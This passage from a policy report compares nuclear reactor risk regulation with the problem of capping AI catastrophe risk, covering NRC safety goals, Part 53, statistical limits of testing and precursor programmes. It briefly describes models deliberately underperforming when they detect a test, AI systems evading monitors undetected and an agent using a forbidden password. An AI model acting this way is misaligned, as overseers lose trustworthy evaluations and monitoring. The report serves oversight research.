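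Common procedures narrow such differences. In the extreme case, teams with the same fault tree and data could disagree only about the arithmetic. Their agreement would show that the result is reproducible, which a court or regulator would value, but every team would miss any accident sequence that the shared fault tree left out. In 1995 the American regulator, the NRC, encouraged the industry to standardise its methods, partly to reduce the variability of plant owners' studies of their own reactors.

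### Conditions that make the method workable

PRA suits reactors because engineers designed them part by part. Drawings show which pump feeds which pipe and which cable powers each pump, so an analyst can trace most of the ways the core might lose cooling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of AI models have no comparable blueprint, because training produces a model's internal structure. Even a reactor's drawings help only if the plant matches them. At Browns Ferry, the builders had not kept the cables of backup systems apart, as the rules required, and this made the fire more serious.

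Most of the parts are also ordinary industrial equipment with long failure records. These records are less reliable for equipment that must work in the heat and steam of an accident, and they don't help with parts that have never failed. Lewis and colleagues single out the reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core, as a part that experts could badly misjudge because nobody had experience of one failing.

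Engineers can say which paths through an event tree end in core damage only because they understand the physics of what happens after these failures. They can calculate how much heat the fuel produces after shutdown and how quickly the water boils away. That tells them how many pumps are enough and how long operators have to start one.

Finally, a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so ten-year-old test results are still some evidence of how the equipment will perform next year. Analysts must update the model when the plant does change, and they cannot assume that one reactor resembles another. An automatic pump shutdown at one of the two reactors in the 1975 study cut the calculated risk from one kind of accident tenfold, but many of the other reactors the study applied its results to had no such shutdown.

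Earthquakes and sabotage fit these conditions poorly, since either can disable several safety systems at once and a saboteur can choose which ones. The NRC's safety advisers gave this as a reason for caution in 1980, when they proposed numerical goals for reactor safety. They thought it would be difficult to show with very high confidence that large-scale fuel melting was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

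## What nuclear regulators do with the calculated probability

In 1986, seven years after disowning the overall risk estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC adopted numerical goals for reactor safety. NRC inspectors check plants against detailed rules about equipment and operation, and the agency uses the goals mainly to judge whether those rules are strict enough. Individual plants do not have to meet the goals. NRC staff later tried to make them binding on new reactors, but the commissioners refused. Some other countries give their numbers more legal force.

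### From limits to goals

The NRC's safety advisers first proposed something closer to a cap. Their 1980 scheme set two levels for each kind of risk, one to aim for and a higher one that the NRC would not accept. The NRC's history of the goals calls choosing such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", and the early proposals differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, would have let a reactor add up to 1 in 100,000 to its most exposed neighbour's annual chance of death. Chauncey Starr of the industry's research institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he compared with the risks people accept in everyday life.

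The NRC kept the idea of a goal and dropped the upper limit. It then tested the goals for two years from 1983. During that time, staff could not use them in licensing and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. Staff also compared the goals with a few earlier regulatory decisions. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but that finding depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

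### What 0.1 percent of existing risk allows

The final policy statement of August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. The first is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

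Two quantitative health objectives turn these goals into numbers. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, and cancer killed about one in 500. The objectives therefore allow

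0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 per year for prompt death

0.001 × 2 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-6 per year for fatal cancer

or one in 2 million and one in 500,000. If 1,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that only just met the first objective, reactor accidents would promptly kill one of them every 2,000 years on average.

These are risks to an individual, so the number of people exposed makes no difference. A plant with 10,000 close neighbours can meet the objective as easily as one with 100, although an accident there could kill a hundred times as many people. If nobody lives within a mile, analysts assume one person does. The objectives therefore do not cap the probability of an accident that kills many people, which is what a law against catastrophe would have to do.

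The result also depends on the area chosen. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom would receive little radiation. The NRC's advisers preferred the area within ten miles, where most of the serious exposure would occur, and the final statement adopted that distance.

### Working numbers for engineers

Comparing a plant directly with the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, which depends on assumptions about wind, evacuation and medicine. Engineers usually work with two simpler substitutes, a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year. A large early release is a release of radioactive material that could cause prompt deaths because it happens before people nearby have left.

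| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk people already bear, per year | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Health objective (0.1 percent of that) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| People it covers | Within 1 mile | Within 10 miles |
| Working substitute | Large early release less than once in 100,000 reactor-years | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Chance that such an accident kills a given person, if substitute and objective are equally strict | 5 percent | 2 percent |

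The last row is the objective divided by the substitute. A plant with a large early release once in 100,000 years meets the objective for prompt death if such a release has less than a 5 percent chance of killing the average person within a mile. NRC staff used existing PRA results to choose 10^-5, which was meant to satisfy the objective without being much stricter than it.

The 1986 statement also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release. Staff worked on a definition until 1993 and concluded that any version would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission, the body of up to five members that heads the NRC, then let them stop. In 2001 it also declined to add the two substitutes, which are the numbers engineers use most, to the official goals in the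 policy statement, which has not changed since 1986.

The NRC compares the mean of the estimated range with these numbers, so unlikely but bad possibilities raise the figure it uses. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a plant's core damage frequency is 10^-5 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 10^-3. The mean is 1.09 × 10^-4, slightly above the benchmark, although the most likely value is a tenth of the benchmark. The mean combines the two possibilities, but someone still has to judge how probable the bad one is.

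### What the goals leave out

The 1983 statement excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. Eighteen years later, the NRC's executive director, William Travers (2001), proposed a *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* with the same exclusion. Analysts have records of how often pumps fail, but no comparable records for estimating how often someone will attack a reactor. Instead, NRC rules specify the kind of attacking force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and the NRC stages mock attacks to test them.

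The objectives also cover only deaths. Staff pointed out in 1997 that the Chernobyl accident had shown that land contamination was a major harm, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because the estimates were too uncertain. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation caused no prompt deaths. An accident like that would add little to the risk measured under the objective for prompt death. The Commission considered the matter again in 2012 and 2013 and chose to update its cost-benefit guidance without changing the goals.

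The calculated probability also leaves out the quality of a plant's management. In 1987 the NRC's advisers wanted an objective for how well a plant is run, because the methods of the time mainly reflected its design. In 1990 all the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety, but they accepted that nobody could quantify it in the same way and told staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

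### Goals for the rules, rules for the plants

In the 1990 decision, the Commission also wrote that "quantitative PRA objectives should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". The NRC had reviewed a sample of PRAs, and the plants appeared to do better than the health objectives required, but the Commission found the results too uncertain to enforce.

The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that Congress left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's rules, though it can demand more when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard. The rules describe things an inspector can check. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, the NRC required older plants to protect the cables of backup systems in specified ways, such as by installing a barrier that can resist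 fire for three hours.

Suppose one plant obeys every rule but has a calculated core damage frequency of 2 × 10^-4, twice the benchmark. Another has a frequency of 10^-6 but has left a required fire barrier open. Only the second plant is breaking the law, although the first is probably more dangerous.

The goals matter more when the NRC considers changing its rules. The advisers had recommended in 1987 that staff use the goals to judge regulations, not individual plants, and keep estimating the risk of a sample of plants. If plants that follow the rules pose more risk as a group than the goals allow, the rules are too weak. The goals also help the NRC decide when to stop adding requirements. Unless a new requirement is needed for adequate protection, the agency can impose it on existing plants only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. A change that lowers the core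 damage frequency by at least 10^-4 clearly counts as a substantial increase in safety.

The NRC also considers a plant's calculated risk when the operator asks to change the terms of its licence. If the plant is already above 10^-4 for core damage or 10^-5 for a large early release, the agency expects the change to reduce that risk or leave it unchanged.

Inspectors also use probabilities to decide how serious a violation is. Take the imaginary plant from the previous section, whose two cooling systems share an electricity supply and whose core damage frequency is 1.1 × 10^-4 per year. Suppose an inspector finds that one system was out of order for four weeks because the operator had skipped required maintenance. During those weeks the frequency was 0.1 × 0.01, or 10^-3 per year. Averaged over the year, the fault added about 7 × 10^-5 to the core damage frequency. The NRC would rate this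 "yellow", the second most serious of its four colours, and would inspect the plant more closely. The violation is the skipped maintenance, which the inspector can prove from records. The calculation affects only the response, so an error in it could lead to too much or too little scrutiny but would not change whether there was a violation.

### The attempt to make the objectives binding

A 2019 law required the NRC to write a licensing rule that would suit any reactor technology. The older rules were developed around water-cooled reactors, while some new designs use molten fuel and have no solid core to damage. In 2023 staff sent the Commission a draft of the new rule, known as Part 53, which would have required each plant to meet the two health objectives along with other safety criteria.

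The NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* explains why staff wanted a fixed limit on total risk. The older rules protect the public through the combined effect of many detailed requirements. The draft replaced these with broader requirements about what a plant's safety functions must achieve, so staff wanted the limit to serve the same purpose. They preferred the health objectives to core damage frequency because the objectives apply to every design.

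Many in the industry objected. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that nobody could have complied with the draft because it required operators to measure effects too small to measure in real time. Among 100,000 people living within ten miles of a plant, other causes of cancer would kill about 200 a year, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 14. A plant exactly at the limit would add 0.2 deaths a year, too few to detect against that variation.

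But an operator could have complied with a law that required only a calculated probability below the limit. The problem would then have been the uncertainty that the 1990 decision identified, because whether a plant was allowed to operate could depend on which of two analysts' assumptions were used.

In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, Commissioner Annie Caputo gave her reasons for deleting the numbers. She pointed out that the NRC had said since 1990 that the safety goals applied to plants in general, not to particular ones. She also argued that federal law requires the agency to consider the cost of any rule not needed for adequate protection, and that a fixed limit on risk would not take cost into account.

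In March 2024 the Commission removed the numbers and told applicants to propose their own measure of a plant's total risk and explain how they calculate it (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2024). The measure should cover all hazards and all states of operation as far as practicable. Operators would not have to show continuously that they met it, and meeting it would not by itself prove adequate protection. The Commission also asked staff to find ways to stop an operator from changing its measure later without the NRC's approval.

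The NRC published the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March 2026, and it took effect a month later. Its central section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires an analysis with "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety", but it gives no number. Another section, *Analysis requirements*, requires the applicant to support its case with a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both, and to update the analysis at least every five years.

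Part 53 does set a numerical limit on radiation dose, rather than probability, for certain specified accidents. The applicant must show that someone at the edge of the site would receive less than 25 rem, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in 80 years. The rule requires the applicant to use cautious assumptions and to rely only on equipment that meets the highest safety standards. Because the rule prescribes the accident conditions to that extent, a reviewer can check the calculated dose without deciding how probable the accident is.

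In its published replies, the NRC (2026) reports that commenters objected to the new wording for opposing reasons. One said the clause indirectly reintroduced the health objectives, and another wanted an "actual number set". A third pointed out that "performance" implies something measurable, whereas risk is calculated. The NRC answered that an objective can concern either a measurable or a calculable outcome. It accepts the health objectives as one way to comply and lets applicants propose others. Many applicants will probably choose the health objectives anyway, as one commenter predicted, because every other measure needs new approval.

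The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the final rule for still lacking a clear definition of "safe enough". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) had urged the NRC and the industry to work together on specific measures that applicants could use and the agency could review. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would accept.

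PRA remained important after the numbers were removed. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), PRA largely complements the older rules but is central to Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment matters most and how to plan for emergencies and security. Power Magazine reports that the NRC has also proposed aligning the older rules with Part 53.

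### How reviewers check a PRA

A regulator that relies on a PRA has to decide whether to trust it. In the United States, the first check is a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. It divides a PRA into parts, such as initiating events, human error and equipment data, and lists what the analysts must do in each. For example, they must search systematically for initiating events and explain why they left any out. The standard gives little guidance on what the calculated probability should be. In a companion guide, the NRC explains how far it accepts the standard.

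The operator then arranges a peer review. A team of specialists who did not build the PRA, many from other plants, typically spends about a week comparing it with the standard. They trace a sample of the calculations, interview the analysts and look at the plant. They record each shortcoming, and the operator must correct it or show that it doesn't affect the decision at hand. The operator usually keeps the full PRA and gives the NRC a summary with the unresolved shortcomings, though NRC staff can ask to examine the rest.

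The NRC also has its own, simpler risk model of each operating plant. If the agency's model gives a core damage frequency five times the operator's, the two sides can compare their accident sequences until they find the cause. The cause may be a mistake or a different assumption about how quickly a crew can restore power. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both rely on much the same drawings and failure records.

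After the review, a reviewer can conclude that the analysts followed accepted practice, that the model matches the plant, and that the result follows from the stated assumptions. The reviewer can also identify which assumptions affect the result most. These findings do not show that the true frequency is below 10^-4, because the list of accidents may be incomplete and some of the probabilities are still judgements.

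A large margin makes the result more useful. If a PRA gives 10^-7 and reviewers doubt that it is wrong by more than a factor of 100, the plant is still well below 10^-4. If it gives 8 × 10^-5, a true value 30 percent higher would put the plant above 10^-4. Under the NRC's Part 53, the margin between the calculated risk and the objective can help determine how rigorous the analysis must be. The Commission also told staff not to treat the PRA standards as a strict checklist, and to consider factors such as a design's simplicity and safety margin. This flexibility makes sense for a reactor with few ways to fail, but it gives reviewers more discretion and makes applicants less certain about what will pass.

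### Countries that give their numbers more force

American practice is not universal. The table compares it with three European systems.

| Country | Main numbers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Individual risk of 5 × 10^-7 per year for prompt death and 2 × 10^-6 for cancer; core damage 10^-4 | Goals for judging rules; no limit on each plant |
| United Kingdom | Individual risk of death from accidents between 10^-4 and 10^-6 per year; accident causing 100 or more deaths between 10^-5 and 10^-7 | Targets for the regulator's assessors; the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable |
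| Finland | For new plants, core damage 10^-5 and large release 5 × 10^-7 per year | Requirements in the regulator's official guides; applicants may propose another way to reach the same safety |
| Netherlands | Individual risk of death 10^-6 per year; accident promptly killing 10 or more people 10^-5 | Limits in a government decree, which applicants must meet to get a licence |

Britain's nuclear regulator publishes its targets as pairs of numbers in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. A new plant should at least meet the upper number. If the calculated risk is below the lower number, assessors need not press for further improvements, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. An operator that refused a cheap and effective safety measure cannot defend itself by showing that its calculated risk is below a target. This structure resembles the scheme that the NRC's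 advisers proposed in 1980.

Britain also sets a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or later, which the American objectives lack. The Dutch decree goes further and lowers the limit a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold. An accident that promptly kills ten or more people may have a probability of at most 10^-5 per year, and one that promptly kills 100 or more may have a probability of at most 10^-7 per year.

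The Dutch limits are the closest of the four to the probability cap described at the start of this report. The Dutch government has given such a number legal force, and the regulator can refuse a licence because of it. The applicant still proves compliance with a PRA, so the regulator has to judge the same kinds of assumptions as the American regulator, but its judgment matters more because the licence can depend on it. The Dutch regulator also has far fewer cases to decide, because the Netherlands has one operating nuclear power plant and the United States has more than 90 reactors.

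## What testing and accident records can show about rare events

A regulator may refuse a licence because of a calculated probability. If that probability is one in 10,000 per year, experience accumulates too slowly to be much help in checking the calculation.

### The rule of three

Suppose a regulator observes n independent trials, each with the same probability p of an accident, and sees no accident. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

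(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so with no events in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Supporting a cap of 10^-4 per year therefore takes about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, equivalent to one company operating for 30,000 years or a hundred companies for 300 years each. Ten years without a catastrophe at one company leave an upper bound of 26 percent per year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record can't rule out one that high. By contrast, a bank that forecasts its daily trading losses can compare its forecasts with about 250 outcomes a year.

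A clean record can also help to choose between two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10^-4 per year and another puts it at 10^-2. The record favours whichever forecaster gave it the higher probability, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities. After ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio is

0.9999^10 / 0.99^10 = 0.999 / 0.904 ≈ 1.1

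An auditor who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the first one a 52.5 percent chance. Raising that to 95 percent requires a likelihood ratio of 20, which would take about 300 years to reach. If the second forecaster had said 10^-3, it would take about 3,300 years.

A single catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by a factor of about 100. But if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts, so every year that could be scored would favour the lower forecast, even if the higher one were correct.

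These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Five safe years with weaker models may be little evidence that a new model with new abilities is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for carrying over evidence from before a software change. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which is usually what a regulator wants to check about a more capable AI model.

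### Testing AI models

AI models answer enormous numbers of requests, but a million harmless answers do not make n equal to a million, because they are not independent trials of a catastrophe. A model that would misbehave only if it controlled something valuable could answer all those requests properly.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a safety test provides. The main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Suppose an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as an unacceptable one. If the unacceptable model's rate is 1 in 100, the acceptable model is about 14 times as likely to get through all 520 prompts without a harmful answer. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, it would be less than twice as likely if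 the unacceptable model's rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would help more than longer tests. If a test could elicit harm from 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of safe ones, a single clean result would multiply the odds that a model is safe by nine. These percentages are illustrative, and finding the real ones would require examples of dangerous models. The test conditions must also resemble actual use, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

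*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes another statistical method, which deals with failures that testers have not yet seen. The method treats all failures alike, regardless of severity. According to the paper, it cannot address an unobserved failure that is improbable but very harmful.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

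Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be less than one in a billion. They assumed that the software was equally likely to fail on every input and that testers could see only whether each output was correct. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

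They then considered two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

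The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the failures were independent. If they were not, its chance of failure could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

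Testing can't establish that the versions fail independently at the required level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared errors occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared error, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk about 300-fold. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another faces the same problem, especially if both learned from similar data.

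Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They thought the exception would seldom apply to real-time control systems, because slower systems usually do more work on each input.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an assessor should believe after software has run for some time without failing, assuming a constant failure rate and realistic tests. An assessor who started with no opinion about the software's reliability should give it a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the assessor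 would therefore need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

An assessor who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but needs a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failure, must practically believe in that chance before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer's good record provides some, but if all n of its earlier products met the requirement, an assessor with no prior opinion would give the next one only an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

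They claimed only that nobody could confirm that software was highly reliable before very long use, not that such software was impossible. One solution was to design systems that did not depend on such software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed an analyst to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants with stricter targets also needed separate safety systems.

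Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected two opposite lessons drawn from the argument. They still thought probability was the natural way to express uncertainty, so they disagreed with engineers who wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults. They also disagreed with those who cited the argument to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by how developers wrote and checked it, complaining that there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. They denied having set a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

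Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubt shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the outputs was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also gave more weight to evidence that a program contains no faults at all. That argument can work for a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it for a large neural network.

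Self-driving cars show what testing can achieve when failures are less rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) represents the safety of an average human driver as one failure per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 300 million miles without such a failure would support that figure, and 5,000 cars each driving 30,000 miles a year could drive that far in two years. But if the miles are too similar, they provide less evidence than the total suggests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that road testing alone cannot support ultra-high reliability, and that other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs about safety before testing began.

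A developer can limit the danger by releasing a system in stages and expanding its use as evidence accumulates. This suits cars, where an early failure would injure a few people, but it gives less protection if a single early failure could be catastrophic.

### The reactor record against the calculations

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core-melt accidents at nuclear power plants in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide because there were so few accidents, running from one per 1,400 reactor-years to one per 13,500.

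The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. If that had been the true rate for all these reactors, the chance of four or more accidents would have been about 0.7 percent. But the pessimistic end of the study's range, one in 4,000, is close to the observed rate. This supports the Lewis review's complaint that people paid too much attention to the single estimate, although the study was about American reactors and the accident record is worldwide.

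Other authors count the accidents differently. The table's last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many accidents if the true rate were one in 10,000, the NRC's working benchmark.

| Count | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), Fukushima as one | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 19% |
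| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima as one | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 6% |
| Raju (2014), Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |
| Visualizing Energy, Fukushima as one | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.003% |

The record is consistent with the benchmark by the first count and almost impossible to reconcile with it by the last. All the counts include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but they differ on smaller accidents. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and another at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting leave these out but include a 1967 accident at a British power reactor that is not on Raju's list. An AI law would need to define which accidents count before anyone could compare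 its cap with a record.

One tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, which can be counted as three accidents or one. Raju counts three because each reactor contributes its own operating time to the total, which is reasonable for estimating how many reactors will be damaged. Rose and Sweeting count one because the meltdowns had the same cause, which is better for a statistical test that assumes independent accidents. The 0.02 percent in the table therefore overstates the evidence against the benchmark.

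Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer designs. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7 × 10^-7 for its EPR, and Westinghouse calculated 5 × 10^-7 for its AP1000. Past reactors melted far more often than that, but most of them were older designs, and the new figures could still be right if the new reactors are roughly 300 to 1,000 times safer. Raju argues that allowing for steady improvement or for differences between regions does not make these calculations credible. Rose and Sweeting did find that the rate of all known incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

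*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) dramatically underestimates accident risk. The accident record supports this criticism for very low estimates, but it can't show which nuclear plants' estimates are wrong, because plants differ and almost none has had an accident.

### What Fukushima implied about Japanese estimates

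The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju points out that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

According to *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026), Japan had been reluctant to make probabilistic risk assessment a full part of its rules before the Fukushima accident. It relied on fixed design assumptions that did not account for extreme natural hazards, and opportunities to build tsunami defences were missed in 2008. The accident therefore discredited the scope of Japanese assessments more than their calculations. Japan's reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years by then, so any estimate as low as 10^-6 per reactor-year would have implied about a 0.15 percent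 chance of any core-damage accident.

Japanese utilities now report core damage frequencies between 10^-6 and 10^-5 per reactor-year, and put the contribution of specific hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis between 10^-10 and 10^-7. The plants have stronger defences than before, so they may well be much safer. But by the rule of three, supporting 10^-10 from experience alone would take 30 billion reactor-years without such an event. Zheng and colleagues worry that adopting the usual goal of 10^-4 in Japan, which these estimates meet easily, would encourage the complacency that preceded the accident.

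### Learning from partial failures

Regulators can learn something before a core melts by studying precursors, which are events that complete part of an accident sequence and then stop. For 100 copies of the imaginary plant with two cooling systems and a shared electricity supply, the calculation implies core damage about once every 90 years but ten initiating events a year. If 40 occurred in a year, the regulator would know that the estimate was too low.

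The Lewis review recommended studying such events, and in 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do so. Plants must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns, and NRC staff use a risk model of the plant to calculate how close each event came to core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* distinguishes two kinds of event. If there was a disruption such as a loss of grid power, staff calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given what else was broken at the time. If equipment was out of order but no such disruption occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as important if it is at least one in 10,000, and as significant if it is at least one in 1,000.

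In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports and selected 24 for analysis, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Nine of these were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. One was a loss of grid power at a Texas reactor, with a 4 in a million chance of core damage. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total calculated risk, so the number of incidents can be a poor measure of risk.

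Precursors provide much better evidence about the early steps of an accident sequence than about the later ones. The NRC still uses its risk models to estimate the probability of core damage, and these models can omit the same sequences as the plant's own probabilistic risk assessment. An unexpected event such as the Browns Ferry fire can reveal an omission, but only after it happens.

### What AI incidents would need

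Precursors could help with the disagreement between the two assessors of the imaginary AI company, who put the chance that its safeguards fail to stop a dangerous attempt at 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. If the safeguards stopped 73 comparable attempts in a row, the record would favour the first assessor by a factor of 20:

(0.99 / 0.95)^73 ≈ 20

That would settle much of the argument without a catastrophe having to occur. But both assessors expected only one attempt per century at each company, so 73 attempts would take 7,300 company-years. Staged attempts could provide enough cases, as long as the model behaves in the exercise as it would in a real attempt. Regulators could also collect records of more common events, such as an AI agent using a password it was told not to use, but they would then need to estimate how often such an event could lead to something worse.

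*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate is harder to make for AI than for a reactor because a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended environments and can produce errors that are hard to recognise. In principle, analysts could update the risk estimate after each incident using a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each event depends on other events. But they must first decide which events to include and how those events are connected.

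For an incident record to be useful, the law would also have to require companies to report defined events, even those that caused no harm. Companies would have to report how much they had used each system, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. They would also have to record the model version and the safeguards in place, so that analysts could judge which incidents were still relevant after an update.

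The hardest requirement is to find the attempts in which an AI system got past its monitor. A plant's operators usually discover a broken pump when they test it, but an AI system that evades its monitor may trigger no alarm. If the monitor's own log is the only source, every recorded attempt is one that the monitor caught, and investigators could not tell from 73 catches in 73 recorded attempts how many others it missed. They would need another source of evidence, such as independent network logs, to count both the caught and the missed attempts.

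## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are estimated

AI companies have few recorded near misses and no catastrophes to count, so analysts use roughly the same method as nuclear engineers. They divide a possible disaster into steps and assign a number to each, using crime statistics and tests of AI models where they can and experts' judgement otherwise.

The most detailed published attempt to estimate AI risk comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Analysts first choose representative scenarios, divide each into factors, and estimate those factors for attackers who have no useful AI. They then pick AI tests that indicate relevant abilities, ask experts how each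 factor would change if attackers had a model that passed those tests, and combine the answers in a simulation. The output is an expected annual loss in dollars, with a range.

### A ransomware attack without AI

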